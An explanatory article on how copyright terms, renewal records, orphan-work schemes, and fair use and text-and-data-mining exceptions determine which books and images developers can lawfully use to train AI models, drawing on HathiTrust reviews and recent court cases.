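# How copyright duration shapes the text and images available for training AI models

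## Copyright terms, the public domain and training data

Copyright gives the author of a text, a picture or a piece of music the exclusive right to copy it for a limited period, the copyright term. When the term ends, the work enters the public domain, the body of works that copyright doesn't protect, and anyone may reprint it, translate it, film it or load it into a database without asking or paying. The public domain also includes works that copyright never covered and works whose owners gave up their rights.

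Developers train AI models to write text and generate images using very large collections of existing text and images. This requires copying the works, so the length of copyright affects what developers can use without buying a licence or defending a lawsuit. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because old books have little in common with the modern web pages that fill most training collections, libraries have never scanned many of the works that are free to use, and some countries allow training on works still in copyright.

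### What copyright covers

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, covers "every production in the literary, scientific and artistic domain", including books, lectures, photographs, maps and architects' sketches. According to the *Summary of the Berne Convention* published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, member countries may not make protection of works from other member countries depend on a formality such as registration. In practice, most apply the same principle to domestic works. A forum post or a holiday photograph is therefore usually in copyright from the moment someone makes it.

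Copyright does not protect facts or ideas. The convention excludes "news of the day" and bare items of press information, and US law protects only an author's specific form of expression. A developer may therefore have someone restate the contents of a 2020 encyclopedia in new words, but needs a legal basis to copy the articles themselves.

### How training uses copies

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The developer assembles a collection of texts, called a corpus, and at each point in it the model assigns a probability to every possible next unit of text. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to slightly raise the probability of the unit that actually follows. For a text of N units, training minimises −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the average negative log probability of each unit given those before it. The model learns grammar,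 facts and style this way, and also picks up the opinions and errors in the corpus. Later stages use much less data and teach the model to answer questions or follow instructions. Image generators learn differently, typically from pictures paired with captions, but they also need copies of the originals.

Training text is measured in tokens. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word is several, so a token averages about three quarters of a word. A novel of 90,000 words is roughly 120,000 tokens, or about one part in eight million of a trillion-token corpus, and large models train on more than that. Adding or removing a single title makes almost no difference to a model's general abilities. If copyright terms matter to those abilities, it is because a shorter term would release many thousands of works at once.

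Copies pile up at every step. Developers download or scan the works, store them, write out cleaned versions without menus and duplicates, convert those to tokens, and load the tokens into the memory of many machines, sometimes repeatedly. The Berne Convention reserves to authors the right to authorise reproduction "in any manner or form", which is broad enough to take in digital copies. (Whether the finished model itself contains copies is a separate dispute.)

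A developer can lawfully copy a work for training if its copyright has expired, the owner permits it, or a legal exception applies. Permission may be a negotiated contract or an open licence, which lets everyone use, change and share a work that is still in copyright. The exceptions developers invoke most are fair use in the United States and text and data mining exceptions elsewhere. Developers can also publish a corpus of expired works, or of openly licensed works if they meet the licence terms, for others to inspect, correct and train on. An exception often allows the developer to copy works but not to republish them.

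The data commons, as distinct from the public domain, is the text and images that exist in machine-readable form and that anyone may republish and train on. It includes both public domain and openly licensed works. A 1930 novel that nobody has scanned is in the US public domain but not in the data commons. A scanned magazine whose legal status nobody has worked out is also outside the data commons in practice. Copyright terms directly govern only the public domain part, because the openly licensed part depends on owners' choices while their copyright lasts.

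### How long protection lasts

In most countries, copyright lasts for a fixed number of years after the author's death. The Berne Convention sets a minimum of life plus 50 years, and member countries may set longer terms. The European Union's *Directive 2006/116/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) prescribes life plus 70. According to its preamble, the 50-year minimum was meant to provide for the author and two generations of descendants, but longer lifespans in Europe had made it too short to do so. Life plus 70 is also the standard term in the United Kingdom, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Public Domain Day 2026* (2026), although a work that a computer generates without a human author is protected for 50 years from its making. The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2026?* lists New Zealand and most of Africa and Asia under life plus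 50.

The United States has two systems of copyright terms. Copyright in works published before 1978 lasts at most 95 years from publication. Under the statute in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, copyright in works created since then lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, except for anonymous works and works made for hire (mostly those that employees produce in their jobs). Copyright in these works lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

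American copyright terms run to the end of the calendar year, and European terms start on the 1 January after the relevant death or publication. Copyrights in both places therefore expire on New Year's Day, which libraries and enthusiasts celebrate as Public Domain Day. On 1 January 2026, works from 1930 entered the US public domain. Jenkins and Boyle's *Public Domain Day 2026* lists Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon* and the first four Nancy Drew books among them. According to the Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2027?*, the next works to enter will be American books and films from 1931 and, in life-plus-70 countries, the works of people who died in 1956.

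A country's cutoff year is the latest publication year whose works are all in the public domain there. For the United States it is the current year minus 96, so 1930 during 2026 and 1931 from 1 January 2027. Sound recordings and unpublished papers follow different rules. A cutoff year is convenient for building a corpus because a program can apply it to millions of books using only their publication dates. But it leaves out many later American works that lost protection early because their owners did not renew the copyright.

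The Berne Convention protects even anonymous texts for at least 50 years from publication. Since the web dates from around 1990, no copyright in text written for it will expire before about 2040 in any country that keeps to the convention. Apart from old material that someone has digitised and put online, web text enters the data commons because its owner licensed it or because copyright never applied.

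US government works are the most important example of works that copyright never covers. Luther College's chart of copyright terms (2023) shows no US copyright in works that federal officers and employees prepare as part of their official duties, so a report that an agency's staff finished last week is already in the public domain in the United States, just as a novel from 1930 is.

Other kinds of work get more protection than their age would suggest, or less:

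- **Photographs.** The Berne minimum is only 25 years from the making of the picture. EU states must give the full life plus 70 to any photograph that is the photographer's "own intellectual creation", and each state decides how to treat the rest. Someone sorting old European photographs may therefore need a judgment about originality as well as a date of death.
- **Sound recordings.** American recordings first published between 1923 and 1946 have 100 years, as the law firm AGG's *Get Your Fix With Public Domain Day 2026* notes. The recordings that came free in January 2026 dated from 1925, five years behind the books. The song and the recording of it are separate works with separate terms.
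- **Unpublished works.** In the United States letters, diaries and manuscripts generally have life plus 70, however old they are, or 120 years from creation if the author is anonymous. Congress added a reward for publishing them by the end of 2002: protection then lasts at least through 2047. A letter by someone who died in 1820, if its owner first published it in 1995, can thus still be in copyright today. The EU gives 25 years of rights to whoever first publishes an old work after its copyright has run out.

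### One novel in three countries

Suppose a French author published a novel in Paris in 1930 and died in 1960. In the United States, copyright lasts 95 years from publication, regardless of when the author died. This applies even if the publisher ignored the American formalities of the time, because the book was still in copyright in France on 1 January 1996. Cornell University's *Copyright term and the public domain* (2018) sets out this rule for foreign works. In France, copyright lasts 70 years from the author's death, and in New Zealand 50. The table adds two other French books for comparison.

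| Book | Free in the United States from | Free in France from | Free in New Zealand from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 1930, author died 1960 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2011 |
| Published 1925, author died 1980 | 1 January 2021 | 1 January 2051 | 1 January 2031 |
| Published 1950, author died 1955 | 1 January 2046 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2006 |

The order in which the three works enter the public domain varies among the three countries. The 1950 book is the first to do so in France and the last in the United States.

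Under the Berne Convention, the law of the country where the owner claims protection applies. In 2026 a laboratory can copy the 1930 novel on servers in the United States without permission, but until the end of 2030 it needs permission to offer a corpus containing the novel for download in France.

No single cutoff year solves this, because in a life-plus-70 country a book's copyright depends on when its author died. A book published when its author was 20 would stay in copyright for 150 years if the author lived to 100, so a cutoff that allowed for such cases would be 1875 in 2026, 55 years before the American one. The alternative is to check that each book was published by 1930 and that all its authors had died by 1955. These checks are enough for the United States and life-plus-70 countries, but not for the few countries with longer terms, which run up to 100 years after death. They also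 require death dates, which are much harder to find than publication dates.

Translations complicate this further because each has its own copyright. Kafka died in 1924, and the German text of *The Castle* has been out of copyright in Germany since 1995. The Public Domain Review lists the first English translation, published in 1930, among the works entering the public domain in the United States in 2026. Edwin and Willa Muir translated it, and Willa lived until 1970, so the English text stays in copyright in Britain through 2040.

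### The rule of the shorter term

A country with a long copyright term does not have to apply the full term to foreign works. Under the rule of the shorter term, also called the comparison of terms, a country protects a work for no longer than the work's country of origin does. Article 7 of the Berne Convention makes this the default, but countries can legislate otherwise. For most books, the country of origin is the country of first publication.

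EU countries apply the rule of the shorter term to works that originate outside the Union and whose authors are not EU nationals. If the author of the 1930 novel had been an American who published it in New York, French protection would end when US protection did, at the end of 2025, five years earlier than for the Parisian novel. If a French citizen had first published it in New York, the full French term would apply. EU members do not compare terms with one another, because doing so would discriminate by nationality.

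The rule has many exceptions. Britain, Japan and India apply it in some form, but Canada, Brazil and Switzerland do not. Older treaties can override it, and the directive lets member states keep longer terms they already granted under such obligations in 1993. In 2003 a Frankfurt court held that a work already in the American public domain was still in copyright in Germany, because an 1892 treaty between the two countries gave American works the German term without comparing it to the American one.

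The United States has no general rule of the shorter term. When Congress restored copyright in foreign works that had lost it through missed formalities, it excluded those whose term at home had already expired, as of 1 January 1996 for most countries. Expiry at home after that date does not affect US copyright. For example, a New Zealand novel published in 1930 by an author who died in 1960 entered the public domain there in 2011 but could stay in copyright in the United States until the end of 2025. To determine a book's status in several countries, a corpus builder may need the author's nationality and the place of first publication as well as the dates of publication and the author's death, and few library catalogues hold all four.

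### How the US term grew

The rule of the shorter term also helped make the American term as long as it is. The history is in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), which WIPO reproduces. The first federal statute, in 1790, gave 14 years from publication, renewable for another 14 if the author was still alive. Congress lengthened the first period to 28 years in 1831 and the renewal period to 28 years in 1909, for a maximum of 56.

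Starting in 1962, Congress passed nine short extensions of older copyrights while it worked on a general revision of the law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms* gives the example of a work copyrighted in October 1907 and renewed in 1935. Its copyright would have expired in October 1963, but the nine extensions kept it in force until the end of 1976, and the new statute extended it to the end of 1982.

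The Copyright Act of 1976 set the term for new works at the author's life plus 50 years, the Berne standard, and gave published works already in copyright 75 years from publication. The Copyright Term Extension Act added 20 years to both terms, making them today's life plus 70 and 95 years. It took effect on 27 October 1998, when works published in 1922 were already in the public domain and those from 1923 were due to enter it nine weeks later. For the next twenty years, no published work entered the US public domain because its term had expired, a gap that Middle Tennessee State University dates from 1999 to 2019. Under the 75-year term, the cutoff year for the public domain would now be 1950.

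Congress extended US copyright terms in large part because of Europe. In 1993, the EU had adopted a term of the author's life plus 70 years and told its members to deny the extra years to works from countries that did not offer the same. American authors stood to lose 20 years of European income unless Congress matched the term. Congress also accepted forecasts that owners with longer rights would invest in restoring old works and distributing them to the public.

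The challengers in *Eldred* were people and businesses that built products on public domain works. They objected to extending copyright in existing works, but did not dispute the term of life plus 70 years for new ones. The Constitution allows copyright only for "limited Times", and they argued that the limit in force when an author secures a copyright is binding. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a "limited" time need not be fixed and that Congress had applied every earlier extension to existing works as well as new ones. It deferred to Congress on whether the extension was wise, so it did not test the forecast about restoration and distribution. Much of the argument for extending old copyrights depends on that forecast, since a longer term cannot induce anyone to write a book that is already written.

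US copyrights began expiring again on 1 January 2019, when works published in 1923 entered the public domain, and the cutoff year has advanced by one each January since. Under current law, it will keep advancing until 2073, when works published in 1977 enter the public domain. Copyright in a book from 1978 lasts until 70 years after its author's death, so the cutoff will stay at 1977 until the last author of a 1978 work has been dead for 70 years, well into the twenty-second century. Individual newer works will enter the public domain long before that, starting on 1 January 2049 with works by authors who died in 1978. From then on, American corpus builders will need authors' death dates as well as publication dates.

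## Works whose copyright status is unknown

Hundreds of thousands of American books published after the cutoff year are probably in the public domain because their owners did not meet the requirements of US law at the time, but no official list identifies them. Before using one, a library or corpus builder must do a rights determination, which is research into whether the work is still in copyright.

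### Checking one American book

If a Chicago publisher brought out an illustrated history of the railways in 1940, its copyright either ended decades ago or lasts through 2035, and a reviewer has to find out which. The largest organised effort to determine the copyright status of such works is the review programme of HathiTrust, a digital library of more than 18 million items from research libraries. *Finding the Public Domain* (Adler, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2016) describes how its reviewers work.

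The reviewer can start by checking for a copyright notice, usually the word "copyright" or the © sign with a name and a year. Before 1978, nearly every American work published without one went straight into the public domain. About 70% of the state government documents that the project reviewed had no notice. For ordinary books, the project was at first reluctant to rely on a missing notice alone, because the scan might have left out the page with the notice.

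If the railway history has a notice, its copyright lasted 28 years unless the owner filed a renewal in the final year, 1967 or 1968. Stanford University keeps a searchable database of book renewals. If the book has an entry there, it is in copyright. A missing entry is less conclusive because a misspelt name or a changed title can cause a search to miss a renewal, so reviewers try several versions of both. The database does not cover magazines, maps or photographs, whose renewals take longer to find. In the Copyright Office's own online catalogue, Adler and colleagues got about seven results for "Kurt Vonnegut" and about 214 for "Vonnegut Kurt".

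An unrenewed book may still be in copyright if it first appeared abroad, because Congress restored many foreign copyrights in the 1990s. *How Large Is the “Public Domain”?* (Wilkin, 2017) states that renewal no longer matters for foreign-language books published abroad between 1923 and 1963, or for English-language books by non-American authors that had no US edition within a month of first publication. For example, if an English author's railway history came out in London a year before the Chicago edition, the lack of a US renewal would probably make no difference.

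Finally, the reviewer looks for material by other people. Photographs and maps may have separate copyright owners, and a chapter reprinted from a magazine may have its own copyright renewal. HathiTrust's reviewers ask whether any part of the book is still in copyright, and doubt about one part can keep the whole volume closed. A text corpus would leave out the photographs anyway, so its builder could use some of these books if the review records showed that pictures were the only problem.

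Two people review each book independently, and an expert decides when they disagree. Reviewers can also mark a book as undetermined, so they don't spend hours on a case that the available records may never resolve. Volunteers for Project Gutenberg, which publishes free e-books, do similar work. Project Gutenberg's *Copyright How-To* guides them through researching the author, then the book's publishing history, then its copyright renewal.

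### How many owners renewed

For decades, the usual estimate was that owners renewed the copyright on only 7% of books, so many people concluded that 93% of American books from 1923 to 1963 were out of copyright. The figure comes from a 1961 study by Barbara Ringer of the US Copyright Office, who apparently compared 3,942 renewals with the 57,065 works registered as "Class A" in the year to June 1932. As Wilkin pointed out, only 13,460 of these were books. Most of the others were pamphlets and contributions to periodicals, whose owners had little reason to renew.

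Carlstone, in *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*, counted again using only books and found a renewal rate of 26 to 33%, depending on which of the Copyright Office's totals one uses. Nearly half of the 1,038 entries Carlstone sampled from the office's printed volume of pamphlets were advertisements or product manuals.

The New York Public Library digitised the registrations of books from 1923 to 1964. NYPL's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) reports 642,000 registrations and 162,000 renewals, a renewal rate of 25%. The rate rose from about 17% for books from the mid-1920s to 35% for those from 1942, then fell to around 27%.

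| Count | Works registered | Share renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office study, all Class A works, year to June 1932 | 57,065 | 7% |
| Carlstone, books, year to June 1932 | 13,460 | 26% |
| Carlstone, books, year to June 1933 | 10,820 | 33% |
| NYPL, books, 1932 | 12,557 | 21% |
| NYPL, books, 1923–1963 | 642,206 | 25% |

The library's overall rate is partly an estimate. From mid-1953 the Copyright Office listed books and pamphlets together, so for 1953 to 1963 the library counted the renewals and assumed that 27% of books had been renewed, as in the years just before. For 1931 to 1963, the years for which renewal still matters in 2026, its table implies about 400,000 unrenewed books, and half of that number depends on the assumption. The library also counted foreign books registered in the United States, many of which regained their copyright in the 1990s. Some of the 400,000 are therefore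 still under copyright, and the inclusion of foreign books probably explains why the library's rate for 1932 is below Carlstone's.

### What HathiTrust's reviewers found

By early 2016, reviewers had examined more than 300,000 American books from 1923 to 1963. Wilkin reports that they found about 50% in the public domain and about 16% in copyright through renewal. They could not determine the status of the remaining third, often because a book contained material by others. The Copyright Office rechecked samples of the decisions and found more than 99% of them correct.

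The 50% is lower than the 75% that a renewal rate of 25% should leave free of copyright, mostly because a third of the books are unsettled. Among the books with a definite answer, about 24% had been renewed, close to the New York figure. If the unsettled books resemble the others, most of them are also free of copyright, but reviewers set them aside for being unusual, so they may differ.

Progress since then has been steady but slow. By October 2022, volunteers had completed more than 800,000 reviews and opened 218,000 books, nearly four reviews per book opened (University of California, 2022). Even at three minutes per review, that is 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person. Hundreds of thousands of closed volumes might still be in the public domain. HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025) reports that reviewers opened 27,000 items in 2024 and found 5,700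 still in copyright.

The expiry of a term also settles a work's copyright status, without any research. Two weeks before the works of 1930 entered the US public domain, Ockerbloom noted in *Birds in hand* that HathiTrust had already opened more than 20,000 items from that year, many of them through copyright review. More than 50,000 others had to wait until 1 January 2026. Some of those were surely in copyright until that day, as *The Maltese Falcon* was, but given the renewal rates of the time, many of the American ones had probably been out of copyright for decades.

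### Finding out when authors died

Library catalogues seldom give the authors' death dates on which life-based copyright terms depend. Partly for this reason, HathiTrust's software uses each new volume's place and date of publication to decide who can read it, according to California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights and Copyright Issues*. Books published in the United States before 1931, or elsewhere before 1901, are available to readers everywhere. Foreign books from 1901 to 1930 are available only to readers in the United States. American books from 1931 to 1963 stay closed until a person reviews them.

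A novel published in London in 1905 by an author who died in 1920 has long been out of copyright in Britain. HathiTrust still withholds it from British readers by default because its software has only the publication date. Adler and colleagues report that the project took on about 170,000 English-language volumes from Britain, Canada and Australia for manual review to correct such cases. A missing death date can block every book by that author, and a book with several authors needs a death date for each. Reviewers also leave most apparently anonymous books undetermined because it is hard to tell whether the author hid their name or is merely obscure.

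An author's death date remains useful once someone has found it. On 1 January 2025, HathiTrust opened another 4,000 items without new research because earlier reviewers had recorded when the authors died.

### Orphan works

Even when a work is known to be in copyright, a user may be unable to get permission because the owner is unknown. An orphan work is one that is or may be in copyright and whose owner cannot be identified or found. In 2011 John Wilkin, then HathiTrust's executive director, believed its collection held more than 2.5 million orphan works. *HathiTrust/Summon Deal Increases Search Access to In-Copyright Works* (Currier, 2011) quotes his estimate alongside a count of 2.2 million public domain items, 26% of the collection at the time. By those figures, about three in ten volumes were orphans. Wilkin's estimate was an informed guess, since confirming it would have meant searching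 for millions of owners.

Estimates for other kinds of collection are even less firm. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it* (2023) cites a 2001 estimate of up to 1.25 billion orphan periodicals, which is too many to be a count of titles. Photographs and films are harder to count than books, because a loose photograph often has no name on it, and a film combines a script, music and moving images that may all have different owners.

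The European Union tried to solve the problem in 2012 with a directive that lets libraries, museums, archives and public broadcasters digitise orphan works and put them online. An institution must first make a "diligent search" for the owner and record the result in an EU database. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) shows that national lists of sources to consult range from 25 in Finland to 229 in Germany, and that some countries require institutions to search every source listed. If an owner appears later, the institution owes compensation. The directive covers photographs only if they are part of another work.

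In October 2022 the database held 7,597 works and had 122 active users. It had been larger before Brexit, when British institutions' entries were removed. Europeana's *Discover the review of the Orphan Works Directive* reports that only 24% of the heritage institutions answering a survey saw significant improvements, and that searches and possible compensation were the main obstacles. Techdirt's *Ten Years Later, The EU Orphan Works Directive Is Officially A Failure* (2022) quotes the Commission's own conclusion that institutions had rarely used the directive.

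Under a second scheme, which the EU adopted in 2019, an institution needs to make only a reasonable effort to establish that a work is no longer on sale. It can then buy a licence from a collecting society, which manages rights for many owners, and the licence also covers owners who never joined. If no sufficiently representative society exists, an exception allows the institution to put the work on a non-commercial website. In both cases, the institution must register the work and wait six months, and owners can opt out at any time.

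Institutions have registered 2.7 million works this way, several hundred times as many as under the orphan works directive. But Wolters Kluwer's *Out-of-commerce regime does not solve access to 20th century heritage* reports that 92% of them are in Slovakia, the Netherlands and Czechia, and that 11 member states have none. Some negotiations with collecting societies have taken four years. If a representative society exists but will not offer acceptable terms, the institution can neither get a licence nor use the exception. The article draws on heritage institutions, which want wider access, but it also gives evidence against the main worry of rights holders, since only 394 of them have withdrawn works, roughly one for every 7,000 works registered.

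In Britain, the government licenses individual orphan works under a separate scheme. Each applicant must also conduct a diligent search, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works annual report*, so the scheme involves the same expense that discouraged institutions elsewhere in Europe.

None of these schemes adds much to the data commons. The two European schemes allow specified kinds of institution to show works to the public, and a British licence covers only the applicant. None of them gives a developer who finds an orphan novel on a library's website the right to republish it in a corpus.

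### Relying on other people's records

Few corpus builders determine the rights status of works themselves. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of Harvard Library books, drawn from 1,075,899 volumes listed in the library's scanning project with Google. HathiTrust holds copies of the same scans under the same barcodes, so a program could look up the status of each volume. Harvard released 983,004 of the volumes, or 91%.

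The high share reflects the age of the collection. Of the volumes with usable dates, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920, so few needed the research that a book from 1940 does.Their copyright status being hard to determine was also not the main reason volumes were left out. HathiTrust had no record for 71,402, most of which nobody seems to have scanned. Another 16,902 were known to be in copyright, and only 3,951 had an undetermined status.

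About a fifth of the released volumes, some 196,000, are coded as public domain in the United States only. Many may also be in the public domain in Europe, because the code often means that nobody has looked up when the author died. Harvard includes the code, the reason for it and the date of the check with each volume, and leaves users outside the United States to make their own legal assessment.

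Records for openly licensed material are less dependable, because anyone can attach a licence to a file. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work, usually without owning it, under a licence that does not apply. For example, a person might upload someone else's lecture to a video site and mark it as free to reuse. If a database copies that label and a corpus builder copies it from the database, the label then looks like documentation of a valid licence.

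To avoid this, Kandpal and colleagues accepted only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a large index of research papers. They also rejected YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts, and picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand instead. For web pages, they searched for Creative Commons licences and then manually checked the 1,000 largest sites, because a licence on a page may cover only one photograph. They also disregarded licences on whole datasets. The licence on FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, for example, covers the compilation but not the individual pages. They still expect some mislabelled text to have got through.

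### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

HathiTrust keeps many public domain books closed to avoid opening a few that are still in copyright. Its reviewers are more than 99% accurate, so their first 150,000 findings of public domain status should include fewer than about 1,500 mistakes. They did not settle the status of more than 90,000 other books. If half of those are in the public domain, the programme wrongly keeps about thirty books closed for each one it wrongly opens.

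Whether to use a book of unknown status depends on the probability *p* that it is in copyright, the benefit *V* of using it if it is in the public domain, and the loss *L* from using it if it is not. Using it is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*. For an unreviewed American book, a renewal rate of 25% gives *p* = 0.25, so *V* must be more than a third of *L*. If a review finds that the book is in the public domain and has a 1% chance of being wrong, *V* need only exceed one ninety-ninth of *L*.

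For a library, *V* can be substantial because a reader may need exactly that book, and *L* is limited because the library can withdraw access if the owner complains. For a training corpus, *V* is small because one more book hardly improves a model, and *L* is large because nobody can recall a corpus that thousands of people have downloaded. Kandpal and colleagues also point to lawsuits against developers that could bring damages in the billions. It is therefore reasonable for the builder to exclude each doubtful book, even though repeating that choice across hundreds of thousands of books removes most of three decades of American publishing. If the law allows training on a book even if it is in copyright, *L* is much smaller and the case for excluding it is weaker.

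## When works still in copyright may be used for training

If the law lets a developer train on a book that is still in copyright, the developer doesn't need to know when the copyright ends. The length of the term, missing renewal records and missing death dates then matter little for training. How far this holds depends on the country. The EU, Japan, Singapore and Britain have statutory exceptions of differing breadth, while American judges apply fair use case by case. According to Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs*, AI companies faced nearly 200 lawsuits by September 2026, and courts had resolved very few of them.

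### The four factors

Fair use allows some copying without the owner's permission. To decide whether a particular use is fair, a judge weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair. Commercial copying is less likely to be.
2. The nature of the work. Novels and songs have stronger protection than factual writing.
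3. The amount copied, compared with what the purpose requires.
4. The effect on the market for the work. Copying is unlikely to be fair if people would use the copy instead of paying for the original.

The age of a work is not one of the listed factors. The same test applies to a novel from 1931 and a novel from last year, although training on an old book that nobody sells can do little harm to its market.

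### How American courts have applied them

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the copies used for training separately from those kept in a permanent digital library. He found that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning the bought books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a printed copy Anthropic had paid for. Keeping pirated books in the library was not fair use, even though Anthropic could lawfully have trained on the same titles if it had bought them.

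Anthropic therefore still faced a trial over the piracy. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. AP (2026) reported a payment of about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, 91% of which authors or publishers had claimed. The payment per book is roughly four times the legal minimum. The settlement covered far fewer than seven million books because many of the files were duplicates and only books with a timely copyright registration qualified. It compensates owners for past copying but does not license future training. It also means that no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case. The journalist John Carreyrou has since sued the company, and *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich,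 2026) lists his case among the pending disputes.

Two days after Alsup's order, another judge of the same court, Chhabria (2025), ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a case brought by thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. He also found the training highly transformative. But he said Meta won because the authors had "made the wrong arguments", as Publishers Weekly quoted him, and he refused to declare Meta's practice lawful in general. The authors' claims about Meta's downloads from pirate libraries continued after the ruling, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Meta wins narrow fair use battle on behalf of AI developers*.

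Chhabria thought the plaintiffs should have argued market dilution. A model trained on thrillers can produce a great many new ones that copy no particular book but may draw readers away from human authors. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he considered this indirect competition "highly relevant" and expected the harm to vary with the type of work. The plaintiffs had not shown that it was happening to them.

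Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce far more competing text than any class of pupils. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the dilution theory would let publishers block non-infringing works and so control genres and styles that copyright doesn't protect. Chhabria's view has some support in the statute, which tells courts to consider the effect of the copying on the market and doesn't require that the harm come from infringing works. An appeals court will probably have to settle the point.

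The one appellate decision among these cases concerns a different kind of system. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It had about ten million opinions, none of them in copyright, but it also needed examples of questions matched to good and bad answers. To supply these, a contractor wrote some 25,000 memos and drew many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

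In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) upheld that decision for the Third Circuit appeals court on 29 September 2026. ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose much like their original one and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did.

Rights holders see the decision as a precedent. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) makes that argument for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it was not deciding a case about generative AI. A chatbot that writes poems differs more from a poetry anthology than the ROSS search engine did from Westlaw. A developer that trains on one publisher's legal database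 to sell a rival database would have much more to fear from the decision.

### Two parts of the US government disagree

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office released an advance version of a report on training generative models. It concluded that only some training would be fair use. The Office considered fair use likely for research models that do not reproduce their sources, and unlikely for commercial developers who copy vast numbers of works to produce competing material, especially if they obtained the works illegally. It accepted market dilution as a form of harm and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

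The Department of Justice sided with the developers in 2026, in a statement to the New York court hearing *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In the statement, quoted by Walled Culture, the department argued that a narrow reading of fair use would harm national security and scientific progress, and that only the largest technology companies could afford the licence fees. Much of the money would go to long-established newspapers, because they have published the most text.

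Neither document binds the judge, who had not yet ruled on fair use as of 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The *Times* and the other publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. The minimum damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion if the court counted each work separately. The publishers have asked the court to reject the fair use defense, arguing that OpenAI and Microsoft want freedom to copy whole articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

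The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but not the chatbot's fetching of web pages to reproduce in its answers. On that view, developers who won on fair use for training could still be liable when their products quote recent text, though they could reproduce public domain text in full.

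### Statutory exceptions

Elsewhere, legislatures have passed copyright laws that permit computer analysis. The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". It has two copyright exceptions for such mining, one for research bodies and one for everybody.

| Law | Who may copy, and why | Can owners opt out? | Can others receive the copies? |
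|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions, for scientific research | No | Not under this exception, which covers only copying |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes | Not under this exception, which covers only copying |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone, if the aim is not for people to enjoy the work | No | Yes, for the same kind of use |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone, for computational data analysis | No | Only to verify results or for joint research |
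| UK, section 29A | Anyone, for non-commercial research | No | Only with the owner's permission |

The EU, Singapore and British exceptions require lawful access, so a developer cannot rely on them after bypassing a paywall. Japan's exception instead excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Singapore's exception is the most straightforward for a company, because it covers commercial training and contracts cannot override it. A British company needs permission to train a commercial model on protected books in Britain.

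Under Article 4, owners can opt out by reserving their rights in any appropriate way, which for online material means a machine-readable one. An owner who opts out can prevent commercial developers in the EU from training on a work only until its copyright expires. Developers with lawful access to a work can already train on it if its owner has not opted out. This includes most orphan works, since owners who cannot be found are unlikely to have opted out. A developer can train on an orphan novel without the diligent search that a library must make before putting it online.

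### How courts outside the United States have ruled

The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had trained models on the publisher's news articles and reproduced the articles in answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) gave the court a non-binding opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, recommending that it decline to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

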